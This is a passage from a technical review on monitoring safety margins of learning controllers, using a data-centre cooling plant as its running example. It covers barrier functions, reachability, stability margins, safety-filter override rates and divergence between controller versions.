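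Supporters of auditing can reply that the remedy is to record setpoints and active constraints alongside the score. Much of this information is already available. Eastman's assessments include setpoint statistics, and Desborough and Miller note that the control system's event log records most operator interventions, which include changes to setpoints and constraint limits. Harris and Seppala recommend recording when constraints are active. They suggest that for a controller that regularly switches between constraints, checking whether it meets its overall objectives may matter more than benchmarking its variance.

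For the cooling plant, the setpoint log could be more informative than the thermometer. A setpoint is a command, so it doesn't scatter like the temperature readings, and its gradual rise would be clear after a month, when it had reached 0.15 °C. If the controller also adjusts its setpoint for weather and load, the engineer would have to compare days with similar conditions, and confirming the rise would take longer.

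Even a complete log shows only the nominal distance between the setpoint and the limit. It would not show that a sensor reads too low or that a fouled exchanger has less reserve capacity, so the engineer has to measure the actual margin directly in the plant.

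## Measuring the distance to operating limits

Control charts, drift detectors and effort signals show that something has changed, but an engineer must then judge whether the change matters. If the cooling plant's inlet air becomes 0.3 °C cooler, a control chart may raise an alarm even though the plant is safer. A rise of 0.3 °C is minor when 3 °C of margin remain but urgent when only 0.4 °C remain. Measuring the margin directly removes much of that judgement.

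In *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) show that a large change in a system's behavior doesn't necessarily put it close to failure. They trained a neural network to balance a pole on a simulated cart, then varied gravity and the pole's length and mass. In many of the new settings, the cart's motion was very different from the training data but its distance from failure stayed large, so a drift detector would have raised false alarms.

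### Signed distances and barrier functions

The simplest measure is the signed distance to a constraint. For a reading x with an upper limit u, it is

m = u − x

which is positive on the safe side and negative beyond the limit. A system with several constraints has several distances, and its margin is the smallest of them. The engineer first has to put them on a common scale, for example by dividing each by its usual daily variation. Lin's cart fails if the pole tilts by more than 12° or the cart moves more than 2.4 units from the centre, and the published margin is the smaller of 12 − |tilt| and 2.4 − |position|. Because the second term never exceeds 2.4, the tilt cannot affect the result until the pole has used up 80% of its own allowance.

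A control barrier function also restricts how fast the system may approach the limit. It is a function h of the system's state that is positive in the safe region and zero at its edge. In a common discrete form, the controller may use up at most a fraction γ of the remaining value at each step:

h(next) ≥ (1 − γ) h(now)

*History-Aware Control Barrier Functionals with Nonsingular Fading-Memory Kernels* (Altunkaya, Demir and colleagues, 2026) requires the safety margin to stay above a set fraction of a weighted average of its past values.

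Both rules stop only fast losses of margin. With γ = 0.1 per day, the cooling plant could lose 0.3 °C of its 3 °C margin on the first day, which is 60 times the actual ramp. A rule that required 90% of the average margin over the previous 60 days would not intervene until about 1.4 °C remained. A controller can therefore satisfy such a condition every day as it approaches the limit, so the operator should log h and track its trend.

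For systems with random disturbances, engineers use a related function called a barrier certificate, B. It is never negative, it is at least 1 outside the safe region, and its expected value never rises from one step to the next. The probability of ever leaving the safe region is then at most B's starting value. A certificate learned from data can become invalid when the plant changes, and Cao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates*, test for this during operation. They keep a score M that starts at 1, and after each step they multiply it by

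1 + λδ

where δ is the latest change in B and λ is a non-negative weight chosen from earlier changes. If the certificate is valid, each factor averages at most 1, and the chance that M ever reaches 1/α is at most α. An alarm at M = 20 therefore has a false-alarm probability of at most 5% per run.

Cao and colleagues tested the monitor on a robot arm with a learned controller and six kinds of injected fault, such as rotated commands and a constant push. The arm left its permitted workspace in 83 of 180 faulty runs. When alarms triggered a stop, that number fell to 19, and there were no alarms in fault-free runs. Many of the exits that the monitor missed happened within 35 to 39 steps, before it had accumulated enough evidence. Cao and colleagues had lowered the threshold at the start of each run to get early warnings, which raised the guaranteed bound on false alarms from 10% to about 27%.

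An alarm from this monitor means that the certificate no longer fits the plant, not that the plant is near its limit. In one simulated system, 47% of runs raised an alarm and none left the safe region. The score also restarts with every run, so a gradual drift over hundreds of runs may never build up enough evidence in any one of them to raise an alarm.

### Reachability values and requirements over time

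A system can be far from its operating limits and still have too little capacity to recover from an upset. A reachability value accounts for this capacity because it is the smallest margin the system would reach if the best possible controller took over now. A negative value means that failure is unavoidable, even if no reading has crossed a limit yet.

Suppose a pump trip warms the cooling plant's inlet air by 0.4 °C a minute for five minutes, until a standby pump takes over. From 24.0 °C, the temperature would peak at 26.0 °C. With a limit of 27.0 °C, the reachability value, which allows for a trip, is therefore 1.0 °C. If fouling delays the recovery to seven minutes, the peak rises to 26.8 °C and the value falls to 0.2 °C. The signed distance from the starting temperature to the limit is 3.0 °C in both cases.

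In *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026) learn this value by reinforcement learning. Apart from a discount factor, the value of an action is the smaller of the current margin and the best value available in the next state. Repeating this calculation over many recorded steps carries information about distant failures back to the states that lead to them.

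Some requirements apply over a period instead of at a single moment. Engineers can write these in signal temporal logic, a formal language with operators such as "always" and "eventually". Each requirement has a robustness value, which is positive when the system meets the requirement and negative when the system violates it. For "always", the robustness is the smallest margin in the period, and for "eventually" it is the largest. If the cooling plant's inlet temperature T must return below 25 °C within 20 minutes of a pump restart, the robustness is the largest value of 25 − T during those 20 minutes. If this value shrank from 0.8 to 0.3 °C over a year, the plant would be recovering more slowly, even though it still met the requirement every time.

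To calculate robustness before the period ends, Lin and colleagues predict the next few states, compute the robustness of the prediction and subtract an allowance for error. Their forecasts reach only five steps ahead, which gives a car time to brake, but detecting erosion also requires the operator to track how the daily robustness values change.

### Stability margins of a learned controller

A loop can also fail by becoming unstable, when its corrections are so strong or so late that they amplify errors. The gain margin is the factor by which the loop's response could grow before it becomes unstable. The phase margin is the extra lag the loop could tolerate, measured in degrees of the oscillation cycle.

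An engineer can measure both without understanding the controller's internal parameters. *A Domain-Knowledge-Aided Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach for Flight Control Design* (2019) describes the procedure for a simulated autopilot. The engineer multiplies the command to the actuator by a factor k and raises k until the loop becomes unstable, then does the same with a time delay Δt. If the loop oscillates at frequency f, the margins are

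gain margin = 20 log₁₀ k decibels and phase margin = 360 f Δt degrees

The autopilot met the usual criteria of more than 6 decibels, which is about a doubling of the gain, and more than 45°.

Small test signals can show how close a control loop is to instability without driving the plant there. *Wing Rock Modeling and Control for Flight-Critical Systems* (2026) gives the phase margin of a linear loop as at least 2 arcsin(s/2), where s is the shortest distance between the loop's frequency response and the point of instability. A fall in s from 1 to 0.5 lowers this guaranteed margin from 60° to 29°. In a temperature control loop, this could happen without any change in the average temperature.

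Phase margin is hard to apply to adaptive controllers because they are nonlinear. *Stability Margins of L1 Adaptive Controller* replaces it with the time-delay margin, the longest extra delay the loop can tolerate before losing stability. *Control of Flight* (2026) uses the same idea and lists a related open challenge, monitoring whether the data contain enough excitation to identify the aircraft's behaviour. A data centre held at one temperature may provide too little excitation, so an estimated stability margin can go out of date without any warning.

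### How often a safety filter intervenes

Many learning controllers run behind a safety filter, an automatic mechanism that changes any proposed action that would leave too little margin. *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) notes that most such filters switch abruptly, replacing the action only when the margin falls below a minimum. A filter's override rate is the share of actions it changes. If successive versions of the cooling controller propose warmer and warmer settings, the filter may hold the temperature steady while the override rate climbs. The override rate is therefore a control-effort signal for the filter, and it is easy to record.

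The override rate is easy to misread. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) describes how a controller trained together with its filter learns to avoid overrides, so a falling rate may mean only that the controller has learned where the threshold lies. The rate also depends on the filter's own assumptions. In *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation* (2026), a filter for small drones with unreliable satellite navigation overrode up to 100% of actions when it assumed the largest position errors, but the number of near-collisions did not measurably change.

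Updating the filter makes the trend in overrides even harder to interpret, but not updating it can be dangerous. *Online Safety Filter for Deformable Object Manipulation with Horizon Agnostic Neural Operators* (2026) reports a robot task in which 57.8% of runs were safe without a filter, 18.2% with a learned filter that did not adapt to the current controller, and 80.2% with one that adapted online. An operator who needs an adaptive filter for protection could also keep a frozen copy just to count overrides.

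### The lowest margin in each cycle

Operators should track the lowest value of their chosen measure in each day, batch or flight, because an average can hide the moment when the system came closest to its limit. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (Beirami and Islam, 2026) compared two safety filters for a learned throttle controller in a simulated F-16. In the hardest test, both had a mean robustness of 0.017, but one met the speed requirement in 75% of runs and the other in 95%. Each filter was tested in 20 runs, so the difference is four runs and could be due to chance, but it shows that filters with the same average can fail a different number of times.

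A loss of margin at the cooling plant could go unnoticed in the same way. If the average temperature stays at 24.0 °C while the standard deviation of the daily readings doubles from 0.5 to 1.0 °C, the average margin is still 3.0 °C, but the lowest margin in a typical 30-day month falls from about 2.0 to 1.0 °C.

How often a system crosses a limit and how far past it the system goes are separate measures. *Neural Barriers* (2026) reports both for controllers that learned online during physical experiments in wind turbulence. One version was past the limit, meaning its barrier value was negative, 1.43% of the time and reached −0.23. Another version, with a better warm start, was past the limit 0.38% of the time and reached −0.01.

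The lowest of 30 independent margin readings has about 2.7 times the standard deviation of their average, so if all the readings warm together, a chart of the average will detect the gradual warming sooner. The minimum also tends to fall as the number of readings grows, so switching from hourly to five-minute logging would make the margin appear to shrink. The operator can keep the average on a control chart for early detection and use the lowest margin to decide how urgent the problem is.

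### From a trend to a time limit

If the margin m is falling at a steady rate r, the time left is m/r. The rate is usually less certain than the margin. The table's figures come from a straight-line fit to the cooling plant's daily readings. These figures assume that the readings are independent and that the fitted slope happens to equal the true one, and they ignore the smaller uncertainty in the present margin.

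| Days of data since the ramp began | Average margin left | Estimated time until the average reaches the limit | 95% band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.75 °C | 550 days | 190 days to never |
| 100 | 2.50 °C | 500 days | 300 to 1,560 days |
| 200 | 2.00 °C | 400 days | 320 to 530 days |

The band is lopsided because the rate is in the denominator, so a small error in a slow rate makes a large difference. The lower end, which is the useful one for scheduling work, hardly changes between day 100 and day 200, while the upper end drops by two-thirds.

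These times apply only to the average. On day 100, the lowest reading in a month leaves a margin of about 1.5 °C. At a loss of 0.005 °C a day, that margin would last roughly 300 days, so the first crossing would come near day 400, close to the earlier estimate.

A forecast of when a system will reach its limit assumes that the drift will continue. *Reinforcing the World's Edge* (Malenfant, 2026) separates what an observer can guarantee from what must be assumed. A cap on the size of each update guarantees a minimum number of updates before the limit, equal to the margin divided by the largest possible loss per update. Setting a latest possible date requires assuming that erosion never falls below some rate, which a past decline cannot guarantee. In Malenfant's simulation of a two-player game, one player's learning eroded a pattern that the other relied on, and halving the learning rate roughly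 doubled how long the pattern lasted.

The cooling plant's operator could use the first guarantee. If a rule limits the average temperature rise to 0.01 °C a day, a 2.5 °C average margin will last at least 250 days, whatever the controller learns. The guarantee fails if the plant or the sensor also drifts.

### A test on 64 continual streams

Malenfant also tested whether a margin monitor warns before performance fails, with a protocol fixed before the final 64 simulated streams. Each stream ran for 18,000 steps without a reset. The state x followed

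x(next) = 1.08x + bu + w

where u is the control action, w is random noise and b is the actuator gain, meaning how strongly the actuator responds to a command. The normal controller applied u = −0.5x plus a small test signal. Leaving aside noise and the test signal, each step therefore multiplied the state by

q = 1.08 − 0.5b

With b = 1, q is 0.58 and disturbances die away. The loop becomes unstable when b falls below 0.16, because q then exceeds 1. Five times in each stream, b drifted down to between 0.045 and 0.075 over 300 to 500 steps and later recovered.

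The monitor estimated b from recent data. It then calculated the share of states between −0.75 and 0.75 from which the next state would stay in that range despite any disturbance of up to 0.08:

share = min(1, 0.67 / (0.75 |q|))

A more resource-intensive backup controller took over when this share fell below 0.95. By the formula, the share reaches 0.95 at b ≈ 0.28, well before the loop becomes unstable. Performance can stay good until the loop is much closer to instability, which would explain why a monitor of recent rewards responded so late. The margin monitor gave an average of 83 steps of warning, compared with 6 for the slope of the reward. Average precision, which is 1 when a signal ranks every approaching failure above every safe moment, was 0.592 for the margin and 0.355 for the slope of the reward.

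| What triggered the backup controller | Mean reward |
|---|---|
| The formula with the true value of b | 0.9945 |
| The margin monitor | 0.9944 |
| The margin monitor's schedule, shifted at random | 0.536 |
| Nothing | 0.460 |
| Low recent reward | 0.458 |

This is strong evidence that measuring a margin can give earlier warning than measuring performance, but the setting was easy. The plant has a single state variable, and the normal controller did not learn; only the estimate of b was updated. Malenfant also gave the margin monitor the coefficient 1.08, the controller's gain and the disturbance bound, while the reward monitor had only the rewards. As Malenfant notes, the comparison therefore does not separate the value of measuring the margin from the value of knowing the plant.

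A second experiment, a foraging game in which a partner's habits changed through learning, was less successful. The planned risk score, based on the level of the margin, had an average precision of 0.526, compared with 0.743 for the slope of the reward. Malenfant then used the recent fall in the margin instead and obtained 0.971, but on the same eight pairings that had prompted the change. A recent fall in the margin may predict failure better than the margin's level, but this needs to be tested on new data.

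### Direction and distance in software operations

Krasnovsky (2026), in *Toward Operationalizing Rasmussen in Evolving Software Systems*, made part of Rasmussen's migration model measurable by building an observer that records both level and direction. The main example is retries, in which a system repeats failed software calls, rescuing some but adding load. Krasnovsky set a limit of 50% on the share of attempts that were retries. Two runs each reached 100 first attempts and 20 retries in a ten-second window, a share of 16.7% and a margin of 33.3 percentage points. Although the margins were the same, the share had just fallen to that level in one run, moving away from the limit, and had just risen to it in the other, moving toward the limit.

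The observer also separates movement of the system from movement of the limit:

change in margin = change in limit − change in retry share

When Krasnovsky lowered the limit to 20% for the second run, that run's margin shrank to 3.3 points with no change in behaviour. The observer also projects the latest direction of movement forward and measures the distance to the first limit in its path. This distance fell from 1.394 to 0.193, in units of relative change with no time scale.

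For these projections, Krasnovsky expresses shares as logarithms of their ratios. A rise from 1% to 2% doubles a component's share, but in raw percentages it is the same size as a rise from 50% to 51%. On a log-odds scale, the first change is about 17 times as large as the second. In a separate experiment, Krasnovsky gradually shifted processor time among 11 software components in 250 runs, each paired with an unchanged control, and monitored both raw shares and log-ratios with a multivariate EWMA chart. The log-ratio alarm came earlier in 207 pairs, at the same time in 40 and later in three, with an average lead of 50 seconds.

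They also raised 9 false alarms on the controls, compared with 6 for raw shares. A stricter threshold, chosen afterwards, equalised the false alarms and kept about three-quarters of the lead. The experiment does not show whether the advantage came from the coordinates or from the chart's calibration. Krasnovsky also cautions that the projected paths are not validated forecasts, and that the retry limits were administrative, with no established connection to service failures. The observer can show that a system is approaching a limit, but whether the limit is set correctly has to be established separately.

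### Unknown limits and faulty estimates

Any measure of margin is wrong if the assumed limit is wrong. If some servers in the cooling plant begin to fail at 26 °C, there is no margin left when a chart shows 1 °C of margin to a 27 °C limit. Fouling also changes the plant's capacity limit every month.

A learned estimate may also be least accurate near the plant's limits, where the operator needs it most. Huriot and colleagues expect larger errors in states that the training data represent poorly, and well-run plants rarely visit the states near their limits. If the controller and the estimator learn from the same sensors and history, they are likely to make the same mistakes.

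Exact calculation avoids the errors of a learned function but quickly becomes impossible as variables are added. A reachability calculation on a grid with 50 points per variable needs 125,000 cells for three variables and about 10¹⁷ for ten. Learned functions need far less computation to use, and the monitor on the robot arm took 0.43 milliseconds per step. The harder problem with them is establishing that the margin they give is correct.

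Supporters of margin monitoring have several replies, the simplest of which is to add an independent estimator, such as a second thermometer or a physical model of the heat exchanger. Disagreement between the two estimates is itself a warning. The second estimator helps only to the extent that its errors are independent of the first's.

Conformal prediction turns past forecast errors into a safety allowance. The operator records how far each forecast of the margin exceeded the actual margin, then subtracts enough from each new forecast to cover, say, 90% of those errors. This works if past and future data are alike, but *Conformalized Signal Temporal Logic Inference under Covariate Shift* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes that assumption as frequently violated in practice. Both Lin's and Huriot's groups therefore use an adaptive version, which increases the allowance after a miss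 and reduces it slightly after a success. The long-run share of misses then approaches 10% however the data change.

The long-run guarantee can take years to become useful. With the settings that Lin and colleagues used, the gap between the actual and intended miss rates is guaranteed to be at most 181 divided by the number of forecasts. Guaranteeing a miss rate below 20% therefore takes 1,810 forecasts, which is about six days at one every five minutes but five years at one a day. The misses may also cluster in the most dangerous week.

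Conformal prediction cannot correct an error that does not appear in the comparison used for calibration. Lin and colleagues assume that the monitor knows the true state. Huriot and colleagues check the learned value against a target calculated partly from the same learned function. A thermometer that reads 1 °C too low could therefore go undetected with either method.

Periodic physical tests can catch such errors. *L1 Adaptive Control with Switched Reference Models* (2021) describes flight tests of self-learning aircraft in which engineers added small test movements to the control surfaces and identified the aircraft's behaviour in real time. In the cooling plant, the operator could run the chillers at full output for an hour each month and measure the heat removed. If each test has a standard error of one percentage point of capacity, fouling that removes one point a month would become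 clear after about three months, with 37 of the original 40 points of reserve left. The operator would still need to learn the temperature at which the servers fail from the manufacturer or from tests on spare machines, because the chiller test does not measure it.

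## Comparing successive versions of a learning controller

Plant measurements can reveal a loss of margin only after it has begun. Engineers can examine a learning controller earlier by storing its parameters before and after every update and giving both versions the same inputs. They can then see how behaviour will change before the new version sends a command. The chiller controller that DeepMind, Google and Trane tested retrained its networks daily, so a three-month trial would have produced about 90 versions to compare.

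Both versions receive the same readings, so weather, load and sensor noise also cancel out of the comparison. Scatter in the temperature readings hides the daily rise in the cooling plant's setpoint, but an engineer can find the exact rise on the first day by subtracting the old version's average setpoint from the new one's. The engineer still has to decide which differences matter.

### Replay, shadow running and simulation

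The simplest way to compare two versions is to replay a set of recorded states through both. Each state contains the temperatures, load, weather and equipment status at one moment. *RIFAR* (2026), a training method for robots that learn one task after another, compares policies (the rules that turn states into actions) this way to choose which old demonstrations to rehearse. It scores each recorded run by the mean of its largest action differences, because an average over the whole run can dilute a local change.

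That dilution is dangerous near a limit. Suppose a new version of the cooling controller changes nothing in 980 of 1,000 recorded states, where the margin is 3 °C. In the other 20, where the margin is 0.4 °C, it raises the setpoint by 0.5 °C. The average change is 0.01 °C. Weighting each state by the inverse of its margin raises the average to 0.07 °C. The largest single change is 0.5 °C. The engineer should also keep the sign of each change, since a change toward cooler air uses more energy but does not reduce the margin.

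In shadow running, the new version receives live measurements and logs the commands it would have sent, while the old version stays in control. This tests the new version under present conditions, which old records may not include. Some companies then release the new version in stages. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes Horizon, a platform whose policy for sending notifications is retrained daily. Estimators first use the old policy's logs to predict how well a new policy will do, and a policy that passes then handles a fraction of live traffic. A cooling plant is harder to divide, but a site with several halls could start with one hall.

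Replay and shadow running test one decision at a time, so they miss effects that build up. Suppose a faulty update makes the cooling controller set each new target 0.01 °C above the current temperature. In shadow running, this appears as a difference of 0.01 °C in each decision. If the new version were in control, it would raise the temperature by 0.01 °C every five minutes. After 288 steps, or one day, the rise would be 2.9 °C, almost the whole margin.

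Engineers can compare two versions of a controller by starting a simulator from the same recorded states and running each version for hours or days with the same weather, load and random numbers. They compare the lowest safety margin each version reaches, with and without an upset such as a pump trip. The result depends on how well the simulator matches the plant. If engineers fitted the simulator when the heat exchanger was clean, it will overstate both versions' margins once the exchanger is fouled.

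### Small updates in one direction

Many learned controllers draw their actions from a probability distribution, so engineers compare distributions instead of single commands. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-likelihood ratio that sets the detection delay of a CUSUM chart, here averaged over the old version's actions. Its unit is the nat. For two normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ and means that differ by Δ, the divergence is

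D = Δ² / (2σ²)

Suppose the cooling controller draws its setpoint from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.158 °C, and each daily update raises the mean by 0.005 °C. The KL divergence between successive versions is then 0.0005 nats.

| Updates | Rise in average setpoint | Sum of the step divergences | Divergence from the first version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.005 °C | 0.0005 nats | 0.0005 nats |
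| 10 | 0.05 °C | 0.005 nats | 0.05 nats |
| 30 | 0.15 °C | 0.015 nats | 0.45 nats |
| 100 | 0.50 °C | 0.05 nats | 5 nats |

A rule that rejects any version more than 0.05 nats from its predecessor would accept all 100 updates, since the divergences between successive versions add up to only 0.05 nats. But the last version is 5 nats from the first, and the two distributions overlap by only about 11%. If the rule compared each version with the first, the divergence would reach the limit on day 10, after a rise of 0.05 °C.

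The sum of the step divergences is misleading because divergence grows with the square of the distance. A hundred equal steps in one direction go 100 times as far as one step, so the divergence is 10,000 times as large. If the same steps went up and down at random, the expected divergence from the first version would be 0.05 nats, which equals the sum. The sum is the same in both cases, so it can't distinguish steady movement from random movement, but a direct comparison with the first version can. Engineers who have not kept the first version can add the square roots of the step divergences and square the total. For normal distributions with a constant standard deviation, this gives the largest possible divergence from the first version, which is 5 nats here.

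Regulators of medical software face the same problem. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) simulated a manufacturer that submits slightly worse versions of a diagnostic model, alternately lowering the share of ill patients the model detects and the share of healthy patients it correctly clears. Each version looks acceptable compared with the last, but the submitted models eventually become worse on both measures. Quality consistently crept down under a policy that compared each version only with the most recently approved one. Policies that required each version to be acceptable against every earlier approved version limited the decline.

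*Certified Behavioral Retention for Continual Adaptation with Held-Out Anchors* (Ariq and Shahid, 2026) turns replay into an automatic gate for new versions. The gate measures how far the proposed version diverges from the current one on recorded states that training never uses, and takes the largest divergence. If that exceeds a budget, the gate blends the old and new parameters and accepts the tested blend closest to the new version that stays within the budget.

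The gate was tested on a model that recognises six human activities from phone sensors and learns from five groups of people in turn. With a budget of 0.05 nats, the average loss of accuracy on a group, measured from its best level, fell from 1.01 percentage points to zero, but final accuracy fell from 93.0% to 88.5%. A model frozen after the first group also showed no such loss, but its final accuracy was only 84.4%. The gate therefore preserved old behaviour partly by preventing useful learning.

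Because this gate compares each proposal only with the current version, small changes can still accumulate. In the normal-distribution example, 100 updates of 0.05 nats in the same direction would leave the controller 500 nats from its starting version. Ariq and Shahid recommend a cumulative budget as well as a budget for each update, and periodic comparison with a stable reference version. They also derive a bound on the total change in average reward. Each update adds √(Hκ/2) of the reward's range to this bound, where H is the number of decisions in a run and κ is the largest divergence in any relevant state. With 288 decisions in a one-day run and only 0.0005 nats per update, each update adds 0.27, so after four updates the bound exceeds the reward's full range and is useless. Replaying the first and latest versions side by side is much more informative.

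### The ν-gap between linear controllers

KL divergence measures how differently two controllers act but does not account for the feedback loop. For linear controllers, engineers can use the ν-gap, a distance Glenn Vinnicombe introduced in 1993 that does account for the loop. It is used with a stability margin b, which is one divided by the largest factor by which the loop amplifies disturbances at any frequency. The margin lies between 0 and 1 and is 0 for an unstable loop.

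For two controllers C₁ and C₂ with one input and one output, the ν-gap is the largest value over all frequencies of

|C₁ − C₂| / √((1 + |C₁|²)(1 + |C₂|²))

This formula applies only if the two frequency responses pass a test that counts how often a certain curve circles a critical point. Otherwise the gap is 1, the maximum. Guerrero, Sandberg and Rojas (2026), in *Data-Driven Estimation of Vinnicombe metric*, explain that the test excludes pairs that seem close but where any gradual change from one to the other passes through a system at the maximum distance. Two versions of a controller that only multiplies the error by a gain pass the test, and raising that gain from 1.00 to 1.04 gives a gap of about 0.02.

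Gevers, in *Identification and Validation for Robust Control*, states the resulting guarantee for a plant P that stays the same:

arcsin b(P, C₂) ≥ arcsin b(P, C₁) − arcsin δ(C₁, C₂)

where δ is the ν-gap. Suppose that a loop starts with a margin of 0.4 and each update has a gap of 0.02. The guaranteed margin is 0.38 after one update, 0.21 after ten and 0.01 after 20. After 21 updates nothing is guaranteed, although each one easily passed a limit of 0.05. For the simple gain, 21 such steps in one direction would raise it from 1 to about 2.6.

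The loop may still be stable at that point, since the guarantee assumes the worst case at every step. Comparing the 21st version directly with the first again gives a better answer. If the updates partly cancelled and the two versions are only 0.1 apart, the 21st version's margin is at least 0.31.

Control engineers met this problem in the 1990s, when they began repeatedly fitting a plant model to data, redesigning the controller and collecting new data. Gevers warns that each round can improve performance while reducing the stability margin, until the loop becomes unstable. The remedy Gevers describes is to re-estimate the margin at each round and keep the gap between the current controller and the next below a fraction of it. *A model reference approach to safe controller changes* (Lecchini, Lanzon and Anderson, 2006) defines a safe change as one that guarantees a chosen share of the margin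 estimated for the current loop. Such rules prevent instability but still allow the margin to erode. If every change may reduce the margin by 10%, a margin of 0.4 can shrink to about 0.04 in 21 changes.

The ν-gap also depends on the units. Doubling a gain from 100 to 200 produces a ν-gap of only 0.005, because the formula compresses differences between large gains. The guarantee remains valid, since the stability margin in those units is also small, but a fixed limit of 0.05 would mean little. MathWorks' *gapmetric*, the documentation for a widely used software function, therefore tells engineers to add weighting functions before using the metric in design.

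A neural network has no single frequency response, so engineers can apply the ν-gap only to its approximately linear behaviour near one operating point, and must repeat the calculation at others. Guerrero and colleagues calculate the gap without deriving a formula for the network. They feed the same signal to two systems, find the frequencies at which the outputs differ most, and concentrate the next signal there. They developed the method for plants and tested it in simulation, but it could suit stored controllers even better, because an engineer can send them any signal without disturbing production.

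### Behavioural change and forgetting

Small changes in a network's parameters can cause large changes in its actions. *Scalable Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Batch Scaling* (2026) describes the finding, first published in 2022, that a single update can change the preferred action in a substantial share of states. Researchers call this policy churn. Tang and Berseth (2024), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect*, found that churn in a network's actions and churn in its estimates of their value reinforce each other, and that reducing churn improved learning. Some changes in the preferred action matter little, because it can flip when two actions are almost equally good.

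Most recent work on longer sequences of updates concerns forgetting, the loss of old skills as a model learns new ones. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that the KL divergence between the updated and original models, measured on the new task, predicted forgetting. It explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in language models. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) found that a larger divergence did not always mean more forgetting. The correlation between the two across its models, methods and datasets was only 0.52, equivalent to about 27% of the variation.

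Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, argue that the divergence should be measured on the old tasks. They trained models that answer questions about images on five tasks in sequence. GRPO and GSPO are standard reinforcement-learning methods, and CPO is their own, which restrains the parameters that moved most during earlier tasks. For a model with four billion parameters, the average accuracies were:

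| Method | Just after learning each task | After all five tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 59.3% | 48.5% |
| GRPO with a penalty for divergence on the current task | 58.7% | 52.2% |
| GSPO | 70.1% | 55.9% |
| CPO | 69.7% | 67.3% |

The penalty on the current task helped somewhat in this model, but not consistently across the three model sizes tested. CPO forgot far less than GSPO and diverged much less on the earlier tasks. Luo, Wang and colleagues accept that divergence on the current task can be a good guide to forgetting when the old and new tasks are similar, which may partly explain their disagreement with Shenfeld and colleagues.

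A plant operator can avoid much of this dispute by testing each update on past operating states. Shenfeld and colleagues measured divergence on the new task because a large general model has too many earlier tasks to test. A cooling plant has a manageable history, already recorded in its logs, so an engineer can also replay January's states through a controller updated on July data. But none of these experiments measured distance to a physical limit, and a controller could keep all its old skills while learning to run the plant warmer.

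### Parameter movement and classifier margins

Li, Coppola and colleagues (2026), in *STABLE*, connect updates to a margin more directly, although theirs is a margin of classification. A classifier gives each possible label a score, and its margin is the correct label's score minus the highest wrong one. Suppose that, near the old parameters, moving the parameters by a distance r changes any score by at most Cr. The correct score can then fall by Cr while a wrong one rises by Cr, so

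loss of margin ≤ 2Cr

The training method STABLE uses this bound. It sets a limit on r and, whenever r exceeds it, pulls the parameters back toward their values at the end of the previous task. After a sequence of 100 image-classification tasks, a lightly adapted vision model had 73.1% accuracy under STABLE and 0.7% under Adam, a standard training method. At the three points in the sequence that Li and colleagues examined, loss of margin correlated strongly with forgetting, with rank correlations of 0.94 to 0.97. When r was within the limit, the largest loss of margin also stayed below their estimated bound.

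The theorem covers classifiers that compare an input with a stored description of each class. Applying it to a controller also requires knowing how a change in the controller's actions affects the plant's physical margin, and that relationship changes as equipment ages. The budget also restarts from the latest parameters at each task, so 100 tasks could together use 100 budgets. Li and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that the latest parameters already support all the earlier tasks. In their test, forgetting accumulated slowly, with the average rising from 8.6% after 50 tasks to 9.9% after 100.

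### Harmless changes, ageing plants and missing states

A large divergence can be harmless. If the cooling controller halves the standard deviation of its setpoints and keeps the same mean, the new version lies 0.81 nats from the old one. The warming ramp takes 40 days to produce the same divergence, but here the plant runs no warmer and the controller explores less. Lowering the average setpoint by 0.5 °C also produces the same divergence as raising it by that amount, 5 nats. Engineers can use divergence to decide which versions to examine, but they need the lowest margin in simulated runs to judge their safety.

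The opposite error, missing a real loss of margin, is more serious, because an unchanged controller can lose margin as the plant ages. In a MathWorks example, the controller stays fixed while the plant changes by a gap of 0.139. The stability margin falls by about half, from 0.196 to 0.100, but a comparison of controller versions would show no difference. The general form of the guarantee subtracts the arcsines of both the plant's gap and the controller's gap from the same starting margin. An engineer who limits how far updates can change the controller therefore has to leave some margin for fouling and wear.

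Recorded states can also omit the conditions that a new version will create. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (2026) points out that a policy that takes different actions also receives different observations. In the cooling plant's original record, a reading of 26 °C would be four standard deviations above average, so a year of daily readings would almost certainly contain none. On the ramp, 26 °C becomes the average on day 400. By then, replaying the original states would test the controller mainly in conditions it rarely encounters.

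Ariq and Shahid bound the divergence in states outside the records. If the divergence is at most ε in every recorded state and changes by at most L per unit of distance between states, then at a distance ρ from the nearest recorded state it is at most ε + Lρ. With ε = 0.05 nats and L = 0.3 nats per °C, the bound 1 °C from the nearest recorded state is 0.35 nats, seven times the bound in recorded states. Their experiment did not estimate L or ρ, so the guarantee is conditional on the values assumed for them.

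Engineers can keep the first version fixed and add new states to the replay set as the plant reaches them. The comparison then covers current conditions, but the first version may respond poorly to temperatures absent from its training, so a difference at those temperatures does not prove that the latest version is worse. Waiting for the plant to reach new states is also a bad way to learn about the most dangerous ones. Ariq and Shahid advise deliberately choosing states that represent rare hazards. For the cooling plant, this would mean adding simulated pump trips and inlet temperatures close to 27 °C before either occurs.

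## Trending exceedances and leading indicators

Engineers can simulate only the hazards that someone has thought of, so safety managers also study what happens in service. Accidents are too rare to show a trend. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) uses the example of a self-steering aircraft that is allowed to run off the side of a runway at most once in a million taxi operations. If the true rate were double that, there would still be a 41% chance of seeing at most one such accident in a million operations.

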